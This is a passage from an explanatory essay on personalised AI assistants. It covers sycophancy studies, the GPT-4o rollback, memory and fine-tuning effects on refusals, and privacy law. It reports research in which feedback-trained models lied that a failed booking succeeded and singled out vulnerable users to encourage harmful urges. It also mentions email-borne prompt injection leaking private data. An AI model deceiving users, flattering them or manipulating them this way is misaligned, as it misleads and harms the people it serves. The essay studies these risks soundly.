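| Under 150 words | Everything except the editor's own questions about health or treatment | The editor, Monday, Wednesday and Thursday | Current |
| Include anything that affects health, safety, money or legal duties | Every answer, whatever its length | The assistant's suggestion, which the editor accepted | Current |
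| Full detail | The editor's own questions about health or treatment | The editor, Wednesday and Thursday | Current |
| Full detail | Medical text for the editor's work | Nothing since the new job | Uncertain, so ask if the request doesn't give a length |
| Leave out rare side effects | Medical answers | The assistant's suggestion, which the editor ignored | Unconfirmed, so not in use |

The assistant could then answer the question about Friday's dinner in two sentences, the first warning about alcohol and the second suggesting a drink that is safe with the medicine.

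## Flattery, manipulation, lost safeguards and exposed data

The editor would object if the assistant left out the warning about alcohol, but faults that the user likes are harder to correct. Suppose the editor pastes in an angry email to a client and asks whether it is fair. The assistant could say that it is, or point out that the client had explained the delay a week earlier. The editor may well prefer the first answer, although the second would prevent a quarrel. Researchers call the first kind of answer sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

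### Approval and interest

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other did not. After eight rounds, people who had used the agreeable version felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

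A feedback cycle can turn a mild preference for agreement into constant agreement. Suppose the editor picks the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A preference model that learns this gives the agreeable answer a slightly higher score, so best-of-N sampling picks it every time. The editor stops seeing the frank answer and can no longer choose it.

How strongly people favour agreement depends on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded about 42,000 examples from three collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this gap came from cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where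 people vote on answers to their own requests, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The editor's ratings resemble Chatbot Arena's votes, so the 23.4-point gap is probably the better guide.

A setting for frank answers may not solve the problem of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that offering people neutral, challenging and sycophantic assistants didn't reduce their preference for sycophancy.

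### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI partly blames the flattery on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update combined this signal with other changes, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases where a user's stored memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

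Before the update's release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The training and the user trial both relied on approval, so the trial was unlikely to reveal answers that pleased people too much. The editor's blind test has the same weakness, so it needs a separate check of the facts.

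### Learning to manipulate

About six months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported more extreme behaviour in a Llama 3 8B model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, it would claim that the booking had succeeded, or try to talk the user out of the trip.

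In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded replies that encouraged the urge, and the background descriptions of this second group hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while it advised everyone else properly. An average over all users would hardly show the problem.

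When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, the model did better on safety tests but still behaved harmfully in the trained settings. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed simulated users whose ratings could be exploited, so the experiment shows what training can produce, not how often it happens. Later evidence shows a milder effect. The GPT-4o update flattered real users, but OpenAI didn't report that it targeted vulnerable ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose marking instructions were based on 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions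 favoured the opposite values.

Personal training removes one obstacle to manipulation. A shared model has to learn which users are susceptible, whereas an adapter trained on one person's ratings only has to learn what works on that person. Learning from edits instead of ratings doesn't fully avoid this problem. If the user deletes every unwelcome caveat, an assistant trained to reduce editing will learn to leave them out.

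### How stored information affects advice

Information about the user in an assistant's context can make it more sycophantic without any training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 American students made an average of 90 everyday requests each to a chatbot. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

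The table shows how often this happened when the model had no context, and the change in percentage points when it had a student's full conversations or a memory profile written from them.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
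| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profiles. Unrelated conversations with no personal details also raised the rate in three models, by 5 to 15 points. The study is therefore good evidence that personalised set-ups can increase sycophancy, but weaker evidence that knowing about the user causes the increase.

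Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these causes better by giving 14 models profiles that either matched the person asking or described someone else. The users were invented, and agreement counted as inappropriate only if the user's claim needed correcting. A matching one-paragraph profile placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while a mismatched profile made little difference. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the question, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no personalisation.

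Notes that a memory system takes from a conversation can do more harm than the conversation itself. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user voiced a mistaken belief in one conversation, and the model later answered a question on which that belief pointed to the wrong option. The study measured how often the model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly with no history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation in context, 18.1% with notes from the memory system Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0, which had added only about 47 tokens of notes. The rates were much lower on science and medicine questions, at 1.1% with the conversation and at most 3.7% with notes.

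The main cause seems to be that the notes leave out parts of the conversation. A memory system may save "believes that white lies are always fine" but discard the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate across the models was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the memory system draw on the assistant's replies as well as the user's, or by storing a summary of the conversation.

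*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains that such notes have lasting effects because the user doesn't have to repeat a belief for it to influence later answers. But a more supportive tone doesn't always mean worse judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models and found more emotional validation in personalised answers, but no consistent change in how the models assigned blame. On open-ended requests for advice, personalised answers were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

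The editor's note about bullets carries little of this risk because it contains no claim about what is true. A note such as "thinks the Harlow contract is unfair" carries much more. The system should store such a belief with any objection to it, and leave the belief out when the editor asks for an independent opinion.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo some of this even when the new examples are harmless. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most versions used LoRA adapters trained on 1,600 examples. The table covers the seven models of standard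 design, each with three adapters per dataset.

| Harmless training data | Adapters that weakened refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| General requests (Dolly) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Coding requests | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| School maths problems | 3 of 21, all on one model | A few points at most on the other models |
| Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

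Training all the weights (full fine-tuning) did more damage than training adapters. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. Training adapters on the first three datasets raised this to between 34% and 59%, while full fine-tuning on them raised it to between 54% and 84%.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by the original model's activations. They then applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured the separation as

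d' = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores

The classifier worked as well as before at the last token of the request in all 138 versions. But at the last token before the answer, where the model computes its opening word, the scores of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. In versions with weaker refusals, the separation between the two sets of scores (d') fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the others. The models therefore still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on how the answer began. A repair should aim to restore that influence.

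The damage also starts early. In the runs where Cao and colleagues tracked it, compliance rose by 9 points after 200 examples and by 22 points by the end. An editor who corrects 20 drafts a day would supply 200 examples in ten working days. Cao and colleagues did not train a model on one person's corrections, but requests for summaries and letters seem to resemble the general datasets more than exam questions.

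The type of data isn't a dependable guide to safety, however. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B kept its refusals after training on maths problems, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same problems substantially weakened them. Differences in the training method may explain the conflict. RefusalGuard's method, which preserves the internal structure behind refusals, protected them much better and kept maths scores competitive. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes similar methods, including one that adjusts an adapter if its changes depart too far from the directions in the weights that matter for safety. Whatever the method, a company that updates the editor's adapter every week should test it with the same set of harmful requests after each update.

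### Notes can weaken refusals too

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the risk. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests with and without memories of an invented user's everyday life. The memories were harmless and true, and nobody had planted them. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and 24.5–29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 9.0% to 21.4–30.9%. Across all models and memory systems, the relative increase ranged from 16% to 244%.

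In one example, a model that had retrieved a memory about hiking misread a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. Memories weakened refusals mainly when they were about the same subject as the request, as when a user with money troubles asked about financial crime. The effect was therefore narrower than that of an adapter, which changes every answer. Guo and colleagues reduced the effect by having the system check whether the memories were making a harmful request seem acceptable.

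This check needs some care, because a user's circumstances can be good evidence of why they are asking. If the editor writes leaflets for patients, a question about the fatal dose of a painkiller probably has an innocent purpose. But anyone can claim to have such a job, and a note of the claim isn't proof. *CAPTURE* (2026) argues for keeping safety constraints where users can't revise them. In the editor's case, a separate model could check requests and answers without reading the notes or training on the corrections.

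Fixed rules can still change in effect if the assistant's beliefs change. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a 2025 essay, gives the example of an AI agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs. Its instruction to be helpful and honest to people would then cover them too, even though the wording stayed the same. The example is speculative, but it shows a limit of any safeguard that lets the assistant store its own conclusions.

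### Which behaviour a user may change

Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2024 that three parties should set the bounds of personalisation, with none able to override the one above:

- **The law** forbids some behaviour for everyone. No user may personalise a chatbot to incite genocide or produce child abuse material.
- **The provider** decides on lawful behaviour that is contested or could harm society. One company might let users give a chatbot far-left or far-right views, while another allows only centrist ones.
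- **The user** controls the rest, such as style, reading level and what the assistant remembers.

Nearly all of the editor's notes concern behaviour the user can change. The provider controls the safety check, so the editor could ask for shorter refusals but not for fewer of them.

It is harder to decide whether the user or the provider should control sycophancy. Asking the assistant to be more supportive can change its advice as well as its style, and the harm may fall on the user or on someone the user has wronged. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation may not lead to outcomes a user would endorse on reflection. A reasonable division would let the editor choose how gently the assistant disagrees, while the provider ensures that it still mentions serious errors.

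Gwern objects to giving the provider so much control. In Gwern's view, commercial chatbots serve their owners, who profit from advertising, subscriptions and eventually replacing the people who use them. Gwern wants each person to have an assistant that imitates that person's values and preferences. This would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when one party acts for another. The assistant wouldn't need a theory of what is good for everybody, because it could ask its user. Gwern also expects it to resist manipulation by outsiders, since it would have only one person to obey.

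The objection to providers has some merit. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that companies could exploit users' dependence on personalised assistants, much as social media companies profit from the time people spend on their sites. Gwern's design also avoids part of the problem with ratings, because a model that learns to write what the editor would write isn't rewarded for pleasing the editor. But it could copy the editor's mistaken beliefs, and it would have no independent reason to be fair to the client in a dispute. Gwern doesn't claim that such assistants would solve the wider problem of making AI safe.

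The two proposals conflict more over what the assistant should refuse to do than over the editor's everyday work. An assistant could keep the editor's secrets, carry no advertising and follow the editor's taste in everything, but still refuse to help with a crime. Loyalty to the user is a good reason to restrict what the provider may do for its own benefit, but not to remove protections for other people.

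### What notes and weights expose

Personalisation requires personal data, and it can encourage people to reveal more. In the Google DeepMind trial, users came to include personal details in their messages faster when the chatbot had memory. Where the system stores this information affects how easily users can check or remove it, and how easily they can lose control of it.

| Where it is | What the user can inspect | How to delete one item | How it could leak |
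|---|---|---|---|
| User notes | The text, if the product shows all of it | Delete the line and its source | The assistant includes it in a message to someone else |
| Preference scores | Named features, as in FaST, or unlabelled numbers | Refit the scores without that feedback | Someone copies the scores and infers the user's tastes |
| A personal adapter | Only its effect on answers | Retrain without that item | Someone with access to the adapter draws facts out of it |
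| Weights shared by all users | Only their effect on answers | Retrain the shared model | Another user's request brings it up |

Notes are the easiest to correct, but anyone who gets hold of them can read them. Gwern points out that a chatbot treats all the text in its context in much the same way, so an instruction hidden in an email might get it to send private information elsewhere. The system can limit the damage by giving the model only the notes needed for each request. An adapter doesn't put the facts into the context, but the model can still reveal them in an answer.

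The company can easily delete all of a user's notes or their personal adapter by erasing the file. Removing a single fact is harder with an adapter than with notes, because the company has to retrain the adapter. But a system that compiles memories from past chats could write a deleted note again if the original chat remains.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have errors corrected and, with some exceptions, to have data erased. Health information has extra protection, and a company often needs explicit consent to use it. These rights clearly cover notes, but whether they cover weights depends on what the weights can reveal. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the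 chance of extracting that data is insignificant. It added that a model designed to reproduce information about a particular person, such as one fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice, isn't anonymous. An adapter trained to write like the editor probably wouldn't be anonymous either.

California gives consumers a similar right to have data deleted, and since January 2025 its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Neither law prescribes a technical method for removing a fact from weights. Gwern's suggested log of training material would help a company comply by letting it retrain an adapter without the deleted item. The company also has to consider people other than the user, because a note about how a client likes to receive letters is also the client's personal data.

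Suppose the editor wants to remove the assistant's information about the medicine that reacts with alcohol. The editor would have to delete the note and the chat that mentioned it, and the company would have to replace any adapter trained on either. The assistant could then no longer warn the editor when asked which wine to serve with the lamb.
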